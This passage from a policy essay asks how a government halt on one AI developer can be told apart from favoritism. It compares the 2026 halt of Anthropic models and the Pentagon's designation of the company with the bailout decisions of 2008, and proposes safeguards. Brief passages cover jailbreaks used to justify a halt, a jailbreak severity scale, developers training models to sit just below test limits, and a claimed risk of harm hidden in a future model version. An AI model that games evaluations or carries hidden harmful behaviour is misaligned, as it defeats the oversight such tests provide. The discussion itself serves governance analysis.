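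Shares create a more direct conflict, since an official who owns part of a company can profit when its rival stops selling. The effect of contracts is harder to predict. A department that depends on a developer's model has reason to oppose a halt, but a dispute over the contract can make the department hostile to the developer. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement in July 2025 and blacklisted it the next year. Financial disclosures would reveal shares and contracts, but an official's hope of a future job is invisible at the time of the decision, and a job offer two years later proves little by itself.

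### What lost time costs

All these routes matter more if a short delay puts a developer far behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a halt stops all progress at one developer while its competitors continue at that pace. After *t* months, their time horizon will be longer than its own by a factor of

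2^(*t* ÷ 3.6).

The table assumes that every developer had a time horizon of 20 hours when the halt began.

| Length of halt | Competitors' advantage | Competitors' time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1.12 times | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 63 hours |

The 18-day figure matches the length of the June halt, but that halt did not stop Anthropic's research. Even if it had, a 12 percent advantage would be within the range that METR's staff note treats as unimportant. A six-month halt would matter more, because if a competitor's model could handle a task of a week and a half and the halted firm's model only half a week, the competitor could sell services that the halted firm cannot offer.

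The calculation assumes that the halted developer resumes at the old pace and never catches up. But it could learn from what competitors had published, or use the time to plan better experiments. It could also fall further behind if researchers and investors left. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. A 10 percent change would put the six-month advantage between about 2.9 and 3.6 times.

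Such an advantage is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same multiple can therefore represent different amounts of progress. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and customers may choose a model for its price or reliability.

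A developer would lose much less research time if only release were halted, because it could keep training new models and using its best one internally. Internal use is increasingly important. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

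Suppose an order did take away a developer's internal AI help and cut its research speed in half. In a three-month halt, the developer would then lose a month and a half of progress, giving competitors an advantage of about 1.3 times instead of 1.8. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the developer would still have its older models. The June order fell between these cases. It left Anthropic's other models alone, but Anthropic said that night that it barred the company's foreign employees from using the two newest. An order about access could therefore also slow some research.

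Customers and revenue are more exposed to a halt. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, or about $178 million a day. If a halted model brought in a fifth of that and nobody switched to an older one, an 18-day halt would cost about $640 million. Many customers would switch, so this is closer to an upper limit. The same report put annualized revenue at $47 billion in May, so Anthropic kept growing quickly despite the halt. A longer halt could still slow research indirectly, because revenue helps pay for the computing that future models need.

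### A halt on every developer

Halting all developers at once would prevent officials from singling out a firm, but it would still help some firms more than others. Suppose Alder sells a model with a time horizon of 20 hours, and Cedar plans to release one next week with a time horizon of 25 hours. A ban on new releases keeps Alder in first place while it lasts. A ban on training helps Cedar, which has finished its model and may still release it. Shutting down every frontier model already in use also helps Cedar, because Alder loses its customers and Cedar doesn't have any yet. An official could therefore favor either company by choosing which kind of universal halt to impose.

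A long ban on training would act much like the barriers to entry that Stigler described. The leader would keep its advantage over firms that had been catching up, and it would go on collecting revenue that it could spend on computing when the ban ended. A leading developer's support for a pause is therefore weaker evidence of public spirit than support from a developer that is behind, though the leader may be sincere and may know more about the danger.

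Developers outside the government's reach would gain too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind the United States, according to Axios. If that estimate still held and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month halt on all American training would close the gap. That risk is a reason to seek international agreement on long halts, but it matters much less for a halt of a few days.

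### The charge that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors

David Sacks thinks the danger comes from the companies asking for regulation. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that a licensing agency, a "DMV for AI", would create long queues for approval and that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wanted.

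Amodei's main answer is that the rules Anthropic supports exempt small firms. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, does not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also points out that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, he told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

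The exemption addresses the complaint about startups fairly well, but it doesn't protect a challenger that has just outgrown it. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 4 percent of its revenue, while a company with $65 billion pays 0.03 percent. The economist Sam Peltzman has made a similar point about rules that may well be worth having. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed after the 2010 financial reforms, according to Conversable Economist (2022).

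Anthropic's support for rules that burden Anthropic does not prove that its motives are good. Salop and Scheffman mention firms that seek costly regulations for their rivals and possibly even for themselves, because a firm can profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more. Exemptions for small firms do not prove good motives either. Stigler found that American oil import quotas gave the smallest refiners a share equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest, which he attributed to small firms' political strength.

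Sacks has offered little evidence that Anthropic's warnings are insincere or that its proposals do more to exclude competitors than to reduce danger. The June halt also fits his charge badly, since officials used the company's own warnings about Mythos to justify stopping its products. Sacks has a good point about centralization, however, because developers would have a strong reason to court an agency that had to approve every frontier model. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that the advantage large chains have in complying with those rules is worth accepting. The comparison is less useful for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, so the loss of one challenger would matter much more.

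### When fear of seeming partial prevents a halt

An overseer that worries too much about favoritism may fail to act when it should. Almost any halt on one developer will help another, so a company that wants to keep a dangerous model on sale can nearly always claim that officials are serving its rivals. The company is also better organized than the people the model might harm, most of whom don't know they are at risk. Stigler's theory of regulation relies on the same imbalance between a small, organized industry and a scattered public.

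Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will use a flaw to cause $10 billion in damage, and that an 18-day halt would prevent it at a cost of $640 million to the developer. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the halt is worthwhile even before counting any injuries. But there is a 90 percent chance that no attack would have happened anyway. The official would then have angered the developer and pleased a competitor, with no disaster to cite as justification. An official who cared mainly about his reputation might therefore wait for more evidence.

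Henry Paulson's refusal to become "Mr. Bailout" shows that fear of criticism can influence an emergency decision. There is no comparable evidence that such fear has stopped officials from halting an AI model. It might explain why no public order followed the Hugging Face break-in, but there are other explanations. An official anxious to look fair could also make the opposite mistake and halt a second developer without good evidence, so that the first could not complain.

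## How can a justified halt on one developer be told from favoritism?

Halting only one developer is often the right decision, because the danger may exist in only one place. Intruders may be using one company's model without its safeguards, or one company may have refused to fix a fault that its competitors repaired within a day. Suppose four developers each earn $20 million a day from their best models, and intruders have broken into one company's model. Stopping that company for 18 days costs $360 million in revenue. Stopping all four costs $1.44 billion, adds no safety, and leaves the first company's customers with nothing to switch to.

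The case for stopping one firm is weaker when nobody knows whether other models share the flaw. On the first day, officials may have evidence about only one model, and it is reasonable to stop that one while they test the rest. A week later, they have had time to test competitors' models for the same flaw. If they haven't, a halt that was fair at the start becomes harder to defend.

### Three questions about a selective halt

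Three questions help to separate a justified halt from favoritism:

1. Did comparators pose the same risk?
2. Did officials ask them for the same remedy, on the same notice?
3. Would officials have made the same decision without the known hostility or tie?

The comparison of risks should focus on the specific danger that officials cited, not the models' general capability. If no other model posed that danger, favoritism is hard to show even when officials dislike the halted company, because they may still be right about its model.

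Even when officials admit that two models were equally dangerous, they can reveal favoritism by imposing different remedies on the developers or giving one more notice. But a company's refusal to cooperate is a relevant reason to treat it differently, provided that officials made the same demand of its competitors and gave them a similar chance to comply.

The hardest thing to establish is whether officials would have made the same decision without hostility toward the developer. The best evidence is how they treated a friendlier company with the same problem, what they wrote before they acted, and whether the measure fits the danger. An order that goes far beyond the danger needs some other explanation. A real concern and a grudge can each be too weak to cause a halt alone but strong enough together, so hostility can be decisive without being the only motive.

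Firms seeking rescue can be compared by their needs and the collateral they could offer. Bear Stearns and Lehman were similar on both, though the dispute over Lehman's assets means there may have been a real difference. The Fed clearly did not offer them equal terms. But there is no evidence that Paulson's tie to Goldman Sachs changed the outcome, and his fear of a political backlash would probably have made him reluctant to rescue any large firm that needed money that weekend. Lehman therefore seems to have been treated selectively but without favoritism, although officials never showed how far its collateral fell short.

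The June 2026 halt is harder to judge, because Anthropic and the government disagree about whether other models posed the same risk. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) argues that if officials believed their own reasoning, they should have sent letters to other developers too. EFF, a digital rights group, suggests that the halt may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic, because models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. Both arguments depend on how similar the models were. Frazier wrote the day after the halt, and officials partly met his objection two weeks later when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

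Anthropic got much less notice than OpenAI, partly because its model was already on sale. Some officials were hostile to Anthropic, but nothing public shows how they would have treated a friendlier company whose model had the same flaw. The messages officials exchanged before the halt might show this.

### What US courts ask

A halted developer could raise similar questions in court under three legal doctrines, but each is weaker when the government cites national security.

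The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection can cover a single person or company. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village had refused to connect Grace Olech's home to the water supply unless she gave it rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She said the village was angry about an earlier lawsuit, but the Supreme Court let her sue without proving that motive. She had to show that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis.

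A developer could claim that singling it out for a halt violated equal protection, but the government can usually defeat such a claim by offering any plausible reason for the difference in treatment, and a security risk is a plausible reason for almost any halt. The developer would also need evidence about its competitors' models, which may be secret. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court barred government employees from making this kind of claim about their jobs, and observed that a police officer who stops one speeding driver among many has not denied that driver equal protection. The government could compare a halt to the traffic stop, although officials could check a handful of frontier developers within days, while an officer cannot stop every speeding driver.

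Another doctrine forbids officials to punish speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, a former head of the New York regulator that later closed Signature Bank. The NRA alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, even though some of the NRA-endorsed insurance was illegal. By the same reasoning, a real flaw in a developer's model would not automatically make a halt lawful if officials used the halt to suppress the developer's views.

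A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government then has to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Shifting the burden helps a halted developer, because officials know why they acted and the company usually doesn't. But judges are reluctant to find that officials exaggerated a threat to national security, so in practice the government's burden may be easier to meet.

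Federal agencies must also explain why they treat similar cases differently. If the explanation is missing or inadequate, a court can overturn the decision as "arbitrary" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had refused to renew the license of a Florida radio station whose owners had been involved in rigged television quiz shows, but had renewed the licenses of NBC, which had broadcast such shows. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the FCC had not explained the difference.

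This doctrine would help a halted developer most, since it would force officials to explain why they had spared its competitors. But Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer that received a letter like the one in June therefore probably could not use the Act to demand that explanation, though it could still sue under the Constitution.

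### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute over government contracts was a major test of these doctrines. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

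Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated how AI would change surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

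Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if the company objected to how the military was using it. He cited Anthropic's restrictive terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its questions about an earlier operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth formally made the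 designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge under a 2010 law, along with the claims about Trump's ban and the contractor boycott. The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

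| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, the boycott and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and granted a permanent injunction |
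| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

In August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It still distinguished Anthropic from other developers only on the grounds that officials did not trust the company. Those officials had tied their distrust to Anthropic's public statements, and Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance".

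The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Anthropic's work and cleared it to support top-secret projects. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. A real fear of sabotage was also inconsistent with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential to national security, and with Michael's email, which showed that he still wanted a deal.

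Lin acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security. Earlier in 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California had rejected a retaliation claim over an executive order, even though the talking points accompanying the order contained hostile remarks. Lin distinguished that case because the order had a legitimate security purpose and no retaliatory language, while the actions against Anthropic themselves contained retaliatory language. Retaliation would be much harder to detect if officials kept quiet about their motives.

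The government has more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a buyer than when it regulates. Lin held that a boycott covering private business went far beyond a buyer's choice, and that Anthropic would win even under the standard more lenient to the government. A halt on an AI model is also regulation, because it stops a company from serving private customers, so officials could not defend it as a choice of supplier.

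The judge also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic its concerns and heard a reply before acting, as the Constitution requires unless there is real urgency. A reply would have been useful because the main concern in the memo was mistaken. Anthropic cannot alter Claude or shut it off once it is running on the military's systems. The government later dropped that argument and said Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. But the Pentagon tests new versions and decides when to install them. Testing might miss a hidden flaw in any developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

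This part of the ruling might help a developer less in an emergency, because real urgency can justify hearing the developer's reply only after the halt.

The designation also failed under the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not an open disagreement about a contract. Hegseth had not explained why a milder measure, such as ordinary procurement rules, would not be enough. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

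Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a fair point about whom the military should buy from, but it doesn't justify a boycott of Anthropic's unrelated business, for which the government conceded it had no legal basis.

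### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges in April weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, and concluded that the balance favored the government.

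At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Other companies' frontier models are also unpredictable, so the case for treating Anthropic differently depends on the government's lack of trust in the company.

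In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. The court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That definition is broader than the one Lin applied because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary, which may partly explain why the two courts differed.

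The two courts considered much the same events but disagreed about what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused its contract terms but said nothing publicly. The majority held that the supply chain risk designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept the terms, not from its public statements, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

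The best comparison would be with a company that quietly refused the same terms, but there may not be one. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no other supplier had ever raised its concerns. OpenAI's contract might serve as a comparison instead. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". If the contract contains enforceable limits like those Anthropic wanted, Anthropic's refusal is a weaker explanation for its designation. If OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, the two companies differed in a way that matters to a buyer.

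If a supplier refuses a customer's terms, the customer has good reason to buy elsewhere but less reason to call the supplier a security risk. The government-wide ban and the boycott went so far beyond the contract dispute that punishment is their most likely explanation. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower. It blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to MeriTalk, so the dispute over terms might explain it even without hostility.

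CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind.

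On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The September decision did not overturn Lin's ruling, which concerned a different statute and is subject to a different appeals court.

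If the September ruling stands, it could make retaliation harder to prove after a halt. Officials who stopped a developer that had refused a request could say they acted on the refusal, not on anything the developer had said. But a developer that refuses will usually explain why, often in public, and a court would have to decide whether officials had punished the refusal or the explanation.

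## What rules could limit favoritism without disabling the halt?

Courts usually rule on an emergency decision after most of the harm is done, so rules that bind officials beforehand could prevent more favoritism than court review. Congress wrote such rules for bailouts in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, partly in response to the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG.

### Congress's answer to the bailouts of 2008

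The Act ended the Fed's power to pick individual companies for emergency loans. The Fed may now lend under Section 13(3) only through programs with "broad-based eligibility", and the Treasury secretary must approve each program. The Fed may not lend to insolvent firms or create a program to keep a single company out of bankruptcy.

The Fed's 2013 draft rule mostly repeated the Act's wording. Critics complained that a "broad-based" program might contain as few as two firms, according to FedFin's *Fed Bows to Criticism Over Emergency Lending Rule*. The final rule, which the Federal Reserve (2015) approved that November, requires each program to have at least five eligible firms. A program must also supply cash to an identifiable market or sector, and the Fed may not design it to save one or more specific firms from bankruptcy. The Fed said it could not repeat the Bear Stearns and AIG loans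 under this rule, even by putting both firms in one program.

Congress still let officials act on a single firm, but through a separate procedure called orderly liquidation, in which the FDIC takes over a large, failing financial firm and winds it up. *Bankruptcy's Lorelei* (Levitin, 2018) says the procedure needs "three keys". The Treasury secretary must decide to use it after consulting the president, and two-thirds of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must usually agree. This resembles the three-agency agreement that Gordon and Muller proposed.

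The FDIC must also usually treat "similarly situated" creditors alike. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and the duty doesn't cover debts that an outside buyer takes on when it buys part of the failed firm. Suppose the firm owes two suppliers $10 million each and can pay half of what it owes. If a buyer takes on the debt to one supplier, that supplier gets $10 million and the other gets $5 million. The buyer may have a good reason, such as needing that supplier's software, but officials could also steer the sale toward a buyer who would pay their friends.

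A Cato Institute article objects that the FDIC can choose which debts to move to a temporary "bridge" company, but Levitin points out that the duty of equal treatment mostly applies to those transfers. Even a perfect version of the duty would not have resolved the main complaint about AIG's banks, because it requires equal treatment only among creditors of the same firm.

### How officials can draw a class to fit one firm

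Casey and Posner (2016), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, think broad eligibility makes favoritism only a bit more difficult, because the government can write the requirements to suit particular firms. Suppose a central bank wants to rescue a lender called Rowan, which owns $19 billion of aircraft leases, while four healthy lenders own $250 million each. A program that lends against aircraft leases would be open to all five firms, but Rowan would hold 95 percent of the collateral. The Fed's rule would forbid the program if its purpose was to save Rowan. But someone would have to prove that purpose, and officials might truthfully say that the whole market for aircraft leases had run short of cash.

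A class can also favor an entire industry. In 1999 and 2000, the federal government created loan guarantees for domestic oil, gas, steel and rural television. Casey and Posner doubt that the guarantees had anything to do with protecting the economy, and call them subsidies for politically favored industries.

Officials can also treat firms within a class differently. The Fed names its 2008 lending facility for investment banks, the PDCF, as a program the new rule would allow. Yet Lehman's broker-dealer got worse terms from that facility than its competitors did. Counting the eligible firms would not have revealed the unequal terms.

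### Why the ban does not suit halts

A lending program for five banks costs little if only one needs it, because the other four won't borrow, but a halt on five AI developers stops all of them even if only one has a dangerous model.

There may also be too few developers to form a class. In June 2026, an official said that no other model exceeded the level set by Anthropic's Mythos. A five-firm rule would have either prevented the halt or pushed officials to include weaker models that they did not consider dangerous.

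Casey and Posner would drop the ban on loans to individual firms even for bailouts. They think the Fed should probably have lent to Lehman individually, and that a broad-based rule could block a necessary rescue in the next crisis. Orderly liquidation is a better model for AI halts because it lets officials act on one firm but controls how they do it.

### The case for discretion

In his 2011 article "In Defense of Bailouts", Levitin argues that no one can measure which firms are too important to fail, because the answer depends on how much damage the public will tolerate. He thinks that in a severe crisis, officials will stretch or ignore a law that forbids a rescue. According to Casey and Posner, he therefore wants a bailout system designed above all for political accountability.

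The June halt gives this argument some support. Congress had given officials no power to halt an AI model, so they stretched export law instead. If Congress banned halts on single developers, a future administration might stretch another statute to impose one.

According to a review in Jotwell, Levitin would also make firms that benefit incidentally from a bailout, such as Goldman Sachs in the AIG case, give money back after the crisis through taxes or compulsory investments. A similar tax on a halted developer's competitors would weaken their incentive to provoke a halt. But it would be hard to tell which customers had switched because of the halt, and if the tax took more than a competitor had gained, it would punish developers for reporting real dangers.

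Another defense of discretion is that known rules invite risk-taking. A bank that knows exactly when the government will rescue it can gamble up to that point, so some scholars think officials should keep banks uncertain. Casey and Posner reply that politically connected firms would face less uncertainty than others, and that a government that wanted uncertainty should choose at random which firms to rescue. Like the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they blame the government's inconsistency for part of the panic in 2008.

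The argument for keeping firms uncertain about when officials will act is weaker for halts than for bailouts. A bailout helps a firm that took too much risk, whereas a halt costs a developer money, so a developer that knows what would lead to a halt has a reason to avoid triggering one. Developers might still train a model to score just below a published limit, but officials could make that harder by keeping the test questions secret.

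Casey and Posner want principles that leave officials free to decide whether to act but limit how they act. They compare this to policing, where an officer may ignore a bicycle theft but needs a warrant for a search if he chases the thief. In a bailout, they want officials to base loan prices on economic conditions, avoid discriminating against foreign firms, and hold a hearing if there is time. They admit that the government cannot refuse to rescue politically connected firms, because every major firm is connected. Even principles that no court could enforce would give the press and the public a standard for judging a bailout.

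Posner had worked for AIG's shareholders in their lawsuit over the terms of its rescue, as the article discloses. That warrants some caution about the article's claim that courts should be able to compensate firms for harsh terms, though it matters less for the article's other principles.

Zywicki (2013), who opposes government discretion in economic crises, says that national security crises may be different because they need a centralized response. An AI halt has features of both, since attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, but a halt also moves customers from one company to another. Officials therefore need freedom to start a halt quickly, but they need less freedom over how long it lasts or which companies it spares.

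### Safeguards for a halt on one developer

Officials could meet most safeguards after a halt has begun, so the safeguards need not delay it. The table applies one possible timetable to the order of Friday 12 June 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log outside contacts and check officials for conflicts | Before the order | 11–12 June |
| Give the company written reasons | With the order | 12 June |
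| Test comparable models for the same fault | 5 days | 17 June |
| Publish a technical panel's findings | 7 days | 19 June |
| Hold a court hearing | 10 days | 22 June |
| End the halt or renew it | 14 days | 26 June |

#### Triggers and the jailbreak severity scale

A law could list in advance the dangers that justify a halt. This would add no delay in an emergency, but the list might leave out a danger nobody had foreseen. Congress could allow halts for unlisted dangers and make those halts expire after, say, three days.

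In June 2026, a written trigger would have made officials choose between their two stated reasons, Fable's capability and Anthropic's refusal to fix the model. The trigger's effect on the halt would have depended on its wording. A trigger that covered any way around a Mythos-class model's safeguards would have applied to Fable, but one that required the jailbreak to give attackers a new ability might not have.

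Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that could supply such a trigger. As Anthropic describes it, assessors give a jailbreak points on four measures:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of targets or attacks it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can discover it

The total determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, but it would rate CJS-0 now because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

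If Anthropic's own tests are right, the jailbreak that led to the halt would also rate zero, because other available models could do the same things. A halted company has an obvious interest in a scale that would have cleared it. But comparing a jailbreak with what other products can do is a sensible way to measure the benefit of a halt, and it makes officials look at competitors.

The comparison also has a serious weakness. If every frontier model had the same dangerous flaw, each would rate zero because the others had it too. Each powerful model that reached the market would raise the baseline for the next. A halt on all the models might then be justified even though no single jailbreak had a high rating.

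Under the draft, assessors may raise a rating if they think the formula understates the risk, but may never lower it. Hostile officials could use that discretion against one developer, so assessors should have to explain any increase in writing. The draft also covers only hacking and does not specify which level would justify a halt.

#### Testing competitors' models

Requiring officials to test comparable models for the same fault would probably have made the most difference in June 2026. Officials could have stopped Fable on 12 June and tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 over the following days. Anthropic says it tried the exploit on eight models, so a government laboratory could probably run similar tests. Officials could test released models through ordinary accounts, but they would need developers' help to test unreleased ones.

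If GPT-5.5 had failed the test in the same way, officials would have had to extend the halt, lift it or explain the difference. They might have extended it to the whole industry to avoid admitting a mistake. A law should therefore require officials to reconsider the original halt before extending it to another developer.

The law should also let officials treat developers differently if they explain why. In the AIG talks, a policy of identical terms gave every bank a veto. A strict rule of identical treatment for AI developers could similarly keep a company that had repaired its model offline until its slowest competitor had repaired its own. The government may also be unable to halt some comparable models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If attackers can use one of them to do the same damage, officials should explain what a halt on an American model would achieve.

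#### Written reasons, contact logs and recusal

Londoño argues that even a strict licensing system set up by Congress would require officials to publish their reasoning and allow an appeal, neither of which the administration's informal process did. The Fed must publish the justification for an emergency lending program within seven days. A halted developer needs an explanation sooner, because it may have to fix the problem to get its model back. Officials could write a one-page statement in an hour or two and put secret evidence in an annex for people with security clearances.

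A written statement of reasons on 12 June would have given Anthropic an early chance to answer the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, if that suspicion was part of the reason for the order. It would also have recorded the officials' reasons before they knew how the public would react, making any later change in their explanation, like Bernanke's over Lehman, easy to spot. Written reasons can still be a pretext, so they are most useful alongside tests of other models.

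Officials should also log who contacted them about a model, when, with what evidence, and whether the caller sells a competing one. Keeping this log takes minutes. In June, it would have identified the five or more companies that called after Amazon's warning. Publishing names immediately might discourage honest reports, so officials could show the log to a court or technical panel and publish it a few months later.

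Recusal means that an official with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to someone else. Federal law keeps officials out of most matters that affect their own finances, but it doesn't require them to step aside because they dislike a company. Requiring recusal for officials in a dispute with the developer would add little delay if each had a deputy ready.

The effect in June would probably have been small. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the halt, as Rozenshtein notes, but the Commerce Department issued the order. Officials in several offices were also hostile to Anthropic. A rule that excluded everyone with a strong opinion of a leading developer might leave nobody who understood the subject, and developers could remove an official by starting a dispute with him.

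#### Automatic expiry

The Fed's emergency lending programs end after a year unless at least five governors vote to renew them and the Treasury secretary agrees. A year is too long for a halt on an AI developer. At the pace METR measured, a halt that stopped all of one developer's progress for a year would leave its competitors' time horizons about ten times longer than its own.

A two-week limit would have shortened the June halt by at most four days, because officials lifted the last controls after 18 days. It might have affected the negotiations more, because on 26 June officials would have needed a reason to continue the halt, whereas Anthropic had to persuade them to end it.

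If a halt has an expiry date, however, a developer could stall until the order runs out and leave a dangerous flaw in place. Officials should therefore be able to renew a halt, but only with current evidence and the consent of another agency, because renewal could otherwise become a formality.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Emergency Guarantee Authority* (2019) describes a harsher form of accountability for an emergency financial power. After the power expired, the secretary who held it would have to offer to resign, and the president would have to defend accepting or refusing the offer. A similar rule for AI halts might discourage vindictive orders, but it would also give a cautious official another reason to leave a dangerous model running.

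#### Amodei's proposal and an independent panel

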